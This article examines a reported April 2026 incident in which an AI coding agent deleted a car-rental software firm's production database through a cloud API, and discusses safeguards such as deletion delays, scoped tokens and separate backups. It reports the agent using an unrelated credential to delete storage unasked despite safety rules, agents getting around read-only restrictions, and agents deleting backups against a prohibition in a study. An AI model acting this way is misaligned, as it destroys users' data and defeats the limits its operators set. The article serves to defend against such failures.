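On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customers. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later gave the provider's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

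The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for an access token to do this, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API, which lets programs control the service. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

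Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and they didn't prevent the deletion.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

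Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

A permission prompt might not have helped much. The agent's request identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`, so an operator would have had to look up the code to learn that the volume belonged to production. A 48-hour delay would have helped even if nobody had understood the request, because the rental firms' missing records would have revealed the mistake in time.

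*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but has no control. When deletion is delayed, an email saying that a database will be deleted in 48 hours gives its owner time to stop it.

### Protecting data from the agent

Crane wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message. Deletion protection is a similar safeguard that makes the provider refuse to delete something until someone switches the setting off. Amazon offers it for databases, and it would have stopped `terraform destroy` from deleting the DataTalks.Club database, though not everything else. It works only if the agent can't switch it off. In Lim and Neo's audits, agents that met a read-only file usually found a way around the restriction.

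Limited credentials would address this. Crane had created his token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but accepts that the setup process made it too easy to create one with access to the whole account. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway should have rejected a request to delete production storage. A token that could only manage domains would have been even safer, but Abdelwahab doesn't list one among Railway's options.

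Salerno and colleagues found that some practitioners who gave agents blanket approvals still kept them away from certain credentials, commands or sensitive code, and three interviewees preferred to confine agents to a particular file or folder. These limits take time to set up, and an agent will sometimes get stuck because it lacks access it needs. An operator who responds by giving it a token with broader access removes the protection.

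Backups need the same separation. Crane found that deleting the volume had also removed its backups, because Railway kept them with the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

An agent may also delete backups deliberately. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory systems still held instructions that someone had withdrawn. In one scenario, a written rule prohibited deleting backups without written approval from the chief information security officer. The agents chose to delete them in 46.1% of trials. In the four other scenarios with a prohibition, they broke it in only 4.6% of trials. The backup rule was the only one with an exception, and the withdrawn instruction was worded to take precedence over it, so the high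 rate may not apply to simpler rules. It is still safer to keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials can't delete.

### What nobody can undo

Undo is harder when several people use the same data. A reader of Aza Raskin's article gave the example of a shared text editor, where someone may already have typed new text in the place where a deleted passage should return. Similarly, restoring last night's copy of a course database would bring back the deleted homework but erase anything students had submitted since then.

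Keeping deleted data also has drawbacks, because a company pays to store it and may have promised a customer to erase it. A 48-hour delay would be harmful when a deletion is urgent.

Some actions can't be undone. An email provider can hold a message for a few minutes before sending it, but can't make the recipient forget it afterwards. If an agent sends a customer list to the wrong company, the operator can ask that company to delete the list but can't be sure that it kept no copy. A leaked password is easier to deal with because its owner can replace it, although someone may have used it first.

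For these actions, the operator can reduce the loss only before approving them, perhaps by sending fewer records or sending the message to one recipient first. A question about scope is most useful here. Before an agent emails 10,000 customers, the harness could require the operator to state who will receive the message and what is attached, and block the email until the answers are correct.
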